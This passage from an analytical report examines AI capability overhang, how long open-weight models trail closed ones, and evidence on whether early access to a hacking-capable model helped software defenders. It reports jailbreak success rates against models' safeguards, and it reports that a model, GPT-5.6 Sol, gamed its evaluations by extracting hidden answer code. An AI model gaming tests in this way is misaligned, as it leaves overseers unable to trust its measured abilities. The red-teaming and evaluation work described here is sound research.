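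The estimate mostly concerns exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch was much less sure that AI had made a jump in its ability to find flaws. Software companies reported far more flaws after getting Mythos Preview, but they were also searching harder, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and earlier models were already good at finding them.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software, but not to ordinary customers. This gave the participants a head start. The model released to the public that month, GPT-5.5, was less than half as far ahead of trend as Mythos Preview. Early access for selected users can thus keep the increase in publicly available capability fairly small when the technical advance is large.

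The same pattern appeared with GPT-6 Astra, whose development OpenAI had slowed in August. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, Astra scored 100% against Sol's 78.5%, and on the harder ExploitGym it scored 42.4% against 30.3%. The answers to ExploitBench might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra again did much better than Sol, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Although the general index showed hardly any change, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking, and limited access to the most advanced of these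 abilities.

There are also signs that progress is speeding up more generally. METR studied Anthropic's models from the inside and concluded that their abilities are advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of this, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.6 times as steep as before fits about as well. The difference matters because a single jump shortens society's preparation time once, while a steeper trend shortens it before every later model.

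### How long before anyone can download it

The clearest sign that the adaptation buffer has run out is the arrival of an open-weight model that matches the closed ones. For hacking, the best measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026. AISI gave open and closed models five attempts at each of the same 70 tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. It then identified the closed model that each open one matched and counted the months between their releases.

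GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged behind closed models by 6 to 10 months.

The open models did worse on the full simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few simulations, and because a model may stall from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. A skilled criminal who can supply the plan may need a model only for the narrow skills, which spread faster.

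The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. So once a downloadable model has an ability, many more people can afford to use it on a large scale.

Across all subjects, Epoch found that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up despite a slightly lower score, if the uncertainty ranges overlap enough. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from the previous August but slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November, which scored 153.5. If the open model must score higher, the average delay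 is six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true delay may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. The average score gap of 8 points also suggests a longer delay, since OpenAI took more than eight months to make about the same gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

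The delay AISI measured had shortened since 2025, whereas the delay Epoch measured had grown slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. They measure different abilities by different rules, so they may both be right, and AISI's figures alone don't show that the buffer is shrinking for every danger. For hacking, the change is large enough to matter. In the earlier illustration, where defenders protect half of the remaining systems every three months, a buffer of 6 to 10 months leaves 10% to 25% of systems exposed, while a buffer of 4 to 7 months leaves 20% to 40%.

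None of this predicts when an open model will match Mythos Preview, as AISI says, because the open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before the jump. An average also can't show when a particular ability will spread. AISI warns against applying its results to other dangers, such as biology.

The buffer can be longer or shorter than the open-weight delay. AISI and Epoch both measure the delay from the closed model's release, but the ability may have existed inside the company for some time before then. The buffer can also be shorter, because some people will misuse a closed model as soon as they can get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden hacking requests and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI has other defenses behind these refusals, but if every defense fails,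 the buffer ends when the model is released.

### Three measurable gaps

Capability overhang is easier to measure if one separates the gap between internal and released models, the gap between ordinary and best use of the same model, and the gap between what models can do and what people use them for.

Dated results from unreleased models show the minimum time by which companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI Astra* (Kira, 2026) reports that an internal version of Astra solved ten long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August 2026. OpenAI released the model 33 days later, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). METR (2026) recorded its observations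 of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November, in text it had agreed for the model's official documentation. METR judged the model a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lead inside a company means its models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. The gaps between a model's existence and its public release look modest so far, but each case shows only that the model existed by a certain date, and it may have existed long before. Some of the delay is also due to caution, as it was with Astra. Delaying a release for safety makes the next public step larger, unless the developer releases something in between.

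Outsiders cannot follow this gap closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a great deal, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is reasonable, since helping competitors would shorten the buffer, but it means the public must take the size of the internal lead on trust.

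Some of the gap between ordinary and best use of a model comes from the software around it. Willison describes a setup that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, reports a score of 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Such a score is therefore a result for the model and its setup together, and someone who runs the same model with simpler software may get less out of it.

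Test results also depend on the token budget, as AISI's hacking tests show. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks under the limit of 2.5 million tokens, but solved it every time without the limit. Across the whole set of tasks, success rates without the limit are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In the simulated attacks, AISI allows 100 million tokens and finds that the newest models would probably do better with even more. A developer that tests a model on a small token budget may therefore release a more capable model than its tests showed. Users can discover the extra ability at any time, and staging cannot control when they do because it happens without a new release.

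The gap between what models can do and what people use them for is the hardest to measure. Some of the best evidence comes from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, was growing faster than use by its other teams, which have access to much the same tools. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing with such agents. Very few people elsewhere can have seen AI used on that scale, so even after years of using chatbots, the public may have had little practice with what these researchers now do daily.

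Spending is a poor measure of ability, and some of what looks like unused capability is work that models still do badly, so people have good reason not to give it to them. To measure unused capability properly, researchers would have to observe people in the same job using the same model, and compare the tasks they give it with the tasks it can do to their standard.

### Why tests and real change come apart

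METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do a day's work. Its test tasks come with full instructions and automatic scoring, and require no prior knowledge of the project. Real jobs depend on other people and on goals that no program can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic checks alone.

Two months after OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, Udinmwen reported that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal figures with time horizons, the lengths of tasks AI can complete, extrapolated from METR's chart.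 At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may account for part of the difference, but the uncertainties in METR's method are far too small to explain a factor of 33.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. METR still rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Training works best where a computer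 can check the answer, so tests made of checkable tasks probably exaggerate how fast AI is improving at everything else.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the practical effect of moving to a newer model. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5, assigned at random, and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but more experiments like it would show how much difference a new model makes to the people who use it, which matters more to adaptation than a test score does.

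For misuse, the bias may be in the opposite direction, because an attacker who can try again needs a model to work only once, while an employer needs it to work nearly every time. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. A model far too unreliable to replace an office worker could therefore be a serious threat. However, AISI's simulated networks are easier than many real targets, since they have no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. It is also unusually easy for an attacker to check whether a hack worked. Fraud and persuasion depend on human reactions, and the tests provide much less evidence about them.

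### Findings that would show the steps are too large

The open-weight delay gives a natural limit for a jump in a dangerous ability. Suppose a model is *J* months ahead of trend and open-weight models match it *B* months after its release. If *J* is greater than *B*, anyone can download the ability before people who trusted the trend expected even the first closed model to have it, so all their planning would come too late.

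Mythos Preview is close to this limit. It appeared in April 2026 with hacking abilities that, on trend, were expected around November. If open models follow 4 to 7 months behind, they will reach the same level between August and November. On these central estimates, the step was too large or nearly so. But the interval is 3 to 13 months, so the step could also have been well within the limit, and the jump may have lengthened the delay because open developers have further to go. GPT-5.5, the model the public actually got that month, was about 3 months ahead of trend, so it was probably within the limit.

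A fairly cheap test could measure the gap between ordinary and best use. Some months after a release, the developer or a body such as AISI could repeat the tests for dangerous abilities on the same model, with a much larger budget and the best software users have built around it. If the model now crosses a danger threshold that it did not cross at release, the developer took a bigger step than it knew. One such result would justify wider safety margins, and repeated results would mean that developers cannot control the size of their steps through releases at all. The gap between internal and released models would be too large if companies regularly had models a full generation ahead of anything the public had used, because lessons from the public model would then come too late to shape the next one.

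AI progress is becoming harder to measure. METR calls its time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring. Its November update added far longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR (2026) also detected GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in its tests more often than any earlier public model, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts. A chart without a visible jump is therefore weaker evidence that progress is coming in small steps than it was in 2025. AISI is building harder simulations with active defenders, which should make the next jump in hacking ability easier to see.

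## Whether early access helps defenders: evidence from software security

AISI's simulations measure how well a model attacks a practice network, but they cannot show whether defenders with the same model would fix real systems before attackers reached them. Software security is a good source of evidence on this because people in the field keep dated public records of vulnerabilities and their fixes.

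### How a flaw becomes public

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to read someone else's files. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. People who find a flaw usually privately tell the vendor, the company that makes the software, and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a patch. Disclosure, the publication of the flaw, normally happens when the patch is released. Disclosure lets users protect themselves, but it also shows attackers where to look on computers that don't have the patch yet.

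A disclosed flaw normally has an entry in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The entry gives the date an authorized organization reserved a number for the flaw, the publication date, the products affected and sometimes the finder. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the security company VulnCheck also keep catalogs of flaws that attackers have used, with the date each flaw's use became known. Researchers can therefore estimate how long a repair took and whether attackers exploited the flaw before or after it. A flaw that attackers exploit before its disclosure is called a zero-day. These records omit flaws that attackers found and kept secret, but most misuse of AI leaves no comparable records.

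### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic, and some had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organizations also got access at launch. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not take part.

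Anthropic offered participants credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the think tank IAPS from soon after the launch, pointed out that the people who maintain open-source software often lack the money and staff to deal with flaws. The big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, also seemed to be missing from the participants. IAPS warned that finding flaws faster could make everyone less safe if repairs did not keep up.

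Discovery was fast. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Progress then depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

### Mosk's natural experiment

The best evidence that this helped comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk treats the launch as a natural experiment, because it gave one group something another could not have and so lets him compare the two roughly as he would in a trial. He collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. He compares the twelve launch partners and IBM mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, that Anthropic's rules excluded for the whole period.

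He compares how much each group's disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it. If *N* is the number of flaws in firm *i*'s products published in month *t*, the model is

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × accessᵢₜ + error

Here *α* is each firm's usual level and *δ* is whatever affected all firms in that month. Access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, which means that disclosures at the Glasswing firms grew to about 2.2 times what they would have been if they had changed at the same rate as the Chinese firms' disclosures. This is about 36 more per firm each month, on a base of 29.

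High-impact flaws rose the most, to two and a half times their earlier level, and flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled. The additional flaws look newly found rather than old reports that the firms had held back, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws that the firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

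Mosk measured repair speed using 658 flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records when each patch comes out. The Glasswing firms did not become slower than other vendors, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system, who had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to pass on patches for the Glasswing firms' flaws.

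He also checked whether attackers had used the newly published flaws, adding a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel and five banks. He followed these firms only until May because some may have joined in June.

| Change at the Glasswing firms | Against Chinese firms | Against large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | +119% | +40% |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.92 points, from 1.42% | −0.61 points, from 1.64% (not significant) |
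| Share exploited within three months | −0.78 points, from 1.73% (not significant) | −1.24 points, from 1.89% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | −0.85 points, from 1.20% | −0.87 points, from 1.42% |

The shares of flaws that attackers exploited fell mostly because the firms published more flaws. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If the firms publish 570 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1% without any attacks being prevented. That is roughly what happened, since the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk's data are too sparse to rule out a moderate rise or fall in that number, but they do rule out a doubling.

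Still, the unchanged number of zero-days is somewhat encouraging. The extra flaws were rated as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, and compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the number with publicly available exploit code grew about as fast as disclosures. Attackers could have used these flaws but, as far as anyone has detected, did not. If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk would not expect a fall yet because, before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in these months.

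Outside researchers, many of whom earn bounties, came to report fewer flaws relative to the firms' own teams. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many as those researchers in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Some of that decline may be part of a shift that began in 2025. But if Glasswing did lead these researchers to switch to other vendors' code, part of the benefit went to companies that never had the model.

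### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose its partners from among the largest software makers in the world, and their disclosures might have grown faster than those of Chinese firms anyway as they adopted other AI tools. Mosk finds no sign of this before March 2026. When he moves the launch date a year earlier as a test, the effect is close to zero, and when he allows the Glasswing firms their own growth trend, disclosures still double. Leaving out any one firm changes little. Ordinary methods can exaggerate certainty with only thirteen treated firms, so he also tried several methods designed for small groups, and these also pointed to a rise in disclosures.

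China's rules complicate the comparison because they require vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict what anyone may share abroad. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month instead of 46, and independent organizations also published more. This is evidence against the possibility that the authorities tightened the rules in April, which would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made the Glasswing effect look larger than it was. Exploitation is harder to compare because the median delay between a flaw's publication and evidence that attackers have used it is 175 days for Chinese flaws and zero for those of the Glasswing firms. Mosk therefore had only eight exploited Chinese flaws to compare with the Glasswing firms' 59, and he calls the fall in the exploited share only suggestive.

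The estimated size of the effect depends most on the comparison group. The 119% estimate compares against Chinese firms, which had no access to any of Anthropic's models, so it could include the benefit of the ordinary ones. Mosk tests for this, and an effect of Mythos Preview remains. But the 40% estimate is a better measure of what early access added, because it compares against 26 other firms that could use the public American models that spring and mostly lacked only Mythos Preview. It is statistically weaker, significant at the 5% level on one of his tests and only at the 10% level on another, and it covers just April and May. Even against the Chinese firms, the monthly effect was only about 27% and 68% in the first two months. It grew afterwards, when other strong models were spreading and companies outside the original group were catching up. Oracle went from 28 disclosures per month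 before the launch to 719 per month from June to September, but outsiders cannot tell which group it belongs in because Anthropic did not name the organizations it added in June.

The finding on repair times is the least reliable. It covers only flaws that vendors eventually fixed, so a flaw reported in May and still unpatched in October is missing from the data. If overloaded vendors postponed their hardest cases, the recorded repair times would not show the delay. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms patched 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, so repairing flaws "as quickly as before" still meant repairing them slowly.

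Finally, a firm that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling anyone, so the count includes only the flaws that firms disclosed. Some of the jump from 4 to 32 internal finds may therefore reflect a new willingness to publish, although firms' habits would have had to change a great deal to explain an eightfold rise.

### Only 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, was much more critical. Seven months after the launch, he could find only 217 flaws that anyone had fixed because of Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his view that the project was "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings".

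Garrity worked from a public ledger in which Anthropic registers findings that it has reported or plans to report. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and 7,349 of them were in the ledger. Removing duplicates and withdrawn entries left 5,276. Of these, 193 were still waiting for Anthropic to report them, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but had no fix on record, and 217 had a fix.

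The headline comparison, 217 out of 37,966, comes to 0.6%. This is not a repair rate, because the 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any crashes or suspected flaws the model came up with, before anyone checked them. As a share of the 5,276, the figure is 4%.

Even 4% is probably too low. On its dashboard for the same day, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 fixed flaws among 5,087 reported ones, or 12%. Garrity's counts of fixed and unfixed reported flaws add up to almost the same total, so the disagreement is about how many have been fixed. The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard because Anthropic keeps the details of a finding secret until its disclosure period ends. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. Garrity (2026) had noticed the mismatch earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts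 Are Starting to Trickle In*, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly.

Whichever number is right, it is compatible with Mosk's result, because Garrity and Mosk looked at different software. The dashboard covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. If Microsoft used Mythos Preview to find and fix a flaw in Windows, the flaw would appear in Mosk's data but not in Garrity's. Microsoft can also assign salaried engineers to the work, while volunteers maintain many of the open-source projects. The Linux Foundation, the open-source organization among Mosk's thirteen, fits Garrity's findings better than Mosk's average. Its disclosures rose from 9 a month to 13 in April and May, then fell back to between 9 and 10.

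They also count different sets of flaws. Mosk's data rarely include unpatched flaws, because publication usually waits for a patch. Garrity counts every flaw the model found, patched or not. If a company used to find and patch 50 flaws a month and now finds 1,000 and patches 100, Mosk would record a doubling of disclosures, and Garrity would record a repair rate of 10%.

Disclosure delays widen the gap further. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a policy under which maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw and details come out 45 days after a patch. If Anthropic reported a flaw in late October and a maintainer fixed it the same week, the flaw might not be identifiable until December.

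Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers still holds. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were confirmed as low severity. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real, but this figure covers only findings that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix as real. More than 3,200 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for all the findings. Claude also overrated the severity of flaws. As of September, among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude had put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while maintainers had put 51.3% there.

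### Between the fix and the update

A patch protects nobody until it reaches users, and before then it can help an attacker. Epoch AI measured this risk in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) by testing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, against the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's open code before ordinary users receive the version that contains them. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. An attempt succeeded if a test user lost a private file just by visiting a web page.

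The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

A criminal group starting from nothing would need far more than $1,000 to do this. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building the test environment, and the group would have to spend a similar amount, though others could then reuse what it built. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. All six Firefox trials succeeded, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, and the trials were not really independent. Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on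 27 October after Epoch reported it. A real attacker would also have to lure people to the page.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which still leaves attackers time to act. If a fix sits in public code for seven days and an exploit takes 12 to 48 hours to develop, users are exposed for at least five days before they can install the update. Epoch's researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

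Real attackers seem to be moving in the same direction. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning known flaws into attacks, rather than to a flood of new zero-days. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 sees most exploitation begin within days of disclosure. An early access program that finds thousands of flaws also leads to thousands of patches that have to be installed before attackers exploit the flaws, so its value depends partly on people who never had access to the model.

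### Black October

In Anthropic's view, GLM-5.3 also ended the defenders' head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in GLM-5.3 looking less safe. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 a little further back, which suggests it was still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. If Anthropic is right, the head start lasted between four and five months.

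A surge of serious disclosures followed. According to Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Selden (2026), in *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*, notes that the October release fixed more flaws than Microsoft had patched in any previous full year, and that November brought another 1,093. Critical flaws in other widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab, were disclosed in the same weeks, and people began to call the month "Black October".

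The name suggests a catastrophe, and some security professionals objected to it. *Black October*, an essay by the blogger Chuck Davis on Between The Hacks, accepted that several of the flaws deserved serious attention. But a serious flaw may not be urgent for every organization, and calling every flaw an emergency does not help anyone decide what to patch first.

On 30 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, revisited a claim he had made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that a month later there was little public sign of harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by the claim but was now nervous, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for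 the expensive, forced change he expected in how the industry handles software. He still thought people would muddle through, and took reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

Lambert's evidence does not support what his original argument implies, that Glasswing, like the slow release of GPT-2, was a precaution against a danger that was never very great. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the largest vendors had been repairing their products with Mythos Preview for more than four months, so we can infer little from a calm September about what would have happened in April without those repairs. Lambert was still right to treat the warnings of disaster as a prediction that events could refute.

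Comparing Mosk's groups is a better test. If the head start protected anyone, attackers should have done relatively more damage after August through the products of firms that never had access than through those of the Glasswing firms. Exploitation of Chinese products takes about half a year to become known, so a fair comparison won't be possible until well into 2027.

### Telling repair from overload

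A record month of disclosures can mean that defenders are fixing old flaws or that they are falling behind. In October, Microsoft's own engineers were mostly fixing them, because the company's advisories came with patches. But its customers then had more than a thousand fixes to assess and install. Disclosure counts can't distinguish progress at one stage from a backlog at the next, so one also needs to know how much work is waiting.

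The plainest measure is the backlog. If maintainers start a month with *U* unrepaired flaws, receive *R* reports and fix *F*, they end it with

*U* + *R* − *F*

The backlog grows whenever new reports outnumber fixes, even if the share fixed is improving. This happened to open-source software under Glasswing. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes in early June. By November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 fixes. The share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the rate of roughly 100 fixes a month over that period, clearing the backlog would take more than three and a half years, even with no new reports. If only half of the reports need a fix, which is not far from Stenberg's experience, it would still take over a year and a half.

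The calculation is rough, because some of that backlog arrived recently and some maintainers fix flaws without saying so. But it points clearly to overload in open-source projects, and it leaves out candidates that nobody has reviewed yet. In October, Anthropic had about 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

Time to repair is a more familiar measure, but it is easier to get wrong. Suppose a team used to receive 100 reports a month and fix them all, with a median of 60 days. It now receives 300, fixes the easiest 100 in 20 days and leaves the rest. The median time for fixed flaws has fallen by two thirds, even though the team is failing to keep up. A better measure is the share of all flaws reported in a given month that had a patch within 90 days. Anthropic already has the dates it would need to publish this for each month's reports. Vendors could do the same for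 flaws they find internally, where the public record is weakest.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists is the measure closest to actual harm, but it is misleading on its own because it shrinks as the total number of flaws found grows. Microsoft's October release fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities, including one Windows flaw that attackers were already exploiting (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). That flaw would have done the same harm in a release of 100. If the share falls while the number of exploited flaws stays level, defenders are finding flaws that attackers were not using. If the number falls too, defenders are finding flaws before attackers exploit them. A rising number alongside a growing backlog would be the clearest evidence that the program is failing.

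None of these measures reaches the user's computer. In a 2024 survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organizations running industrial equipment applied patches monthly or more often. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the software company Chainguard reports that it had collected more than 40,000 AI findings since June. Many concerned flaws that developers had removed from the newest version without publishing a CVE entry, while the old version was still in wide use. Security agencies could scan the internet to measure the share of systems still running a version with a known flaw 30 days after its patch came out. If that share rises as disclosures increase, vendors are producing patches faster than their customers can install them.

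## What trials and surveys show about how people and organizations adjust

For the general public, the case for staged deployment rests on the assumption that people who have lived with weaker AI systems become better at handling stronger ones. This is less certain than a software company's ability to learn what to repair from a list of flaws. Researchers have tested parts of the assumption in controlled trials, mostly by showing people a harmless deception and then checking whether they fall for the next one.

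### Lessons from simulated phishing

Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake. This is staged exposure on a small scale, since people are supposed to learn from a safe version of the danger before they face a real attack.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. Four groups got different kinds of lesson after clicking a link in a simulated phishing email, and the fifth saw only an error page. Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of untrained staff clicked, compared with about 12% of trained staff. With so many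 participants the effect is almost certainly real, but it is small. In an office of 30 people who act independently, the chance that at least one clicks would fall from 99% to 98%.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. A hospital that sent the vacation email first and the password email last, with no untrained group for comparison, would have mistaken the drop in clicks for a large effect of its training.

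Ho and colleagues found two reasons why the staff learned so little. First, only people who clicked got a lesson, which in a typical campaign was one person in ten. Many of the others were also at risk, since the share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Second, staff completed only 24% of the lessons, and over half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. People who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than people who had received one without finishing it, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

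The same two problems could arise with real AI harms. The people who learn from a small harm are mainly those it affects, and if it is mild they have little reason to study it. But someone who has lost money to a fraud will probably think about it for more than ten seconds, so the trial may understate how much people learn from real damage.

Earlier company trials were no more encouraging. Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) and found that those who got training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning staff of consequences if they failed again. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people of the danger. News about a powerful new model could also remind them, but reminders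 make people more careful without making them better at recognizing a good fake.

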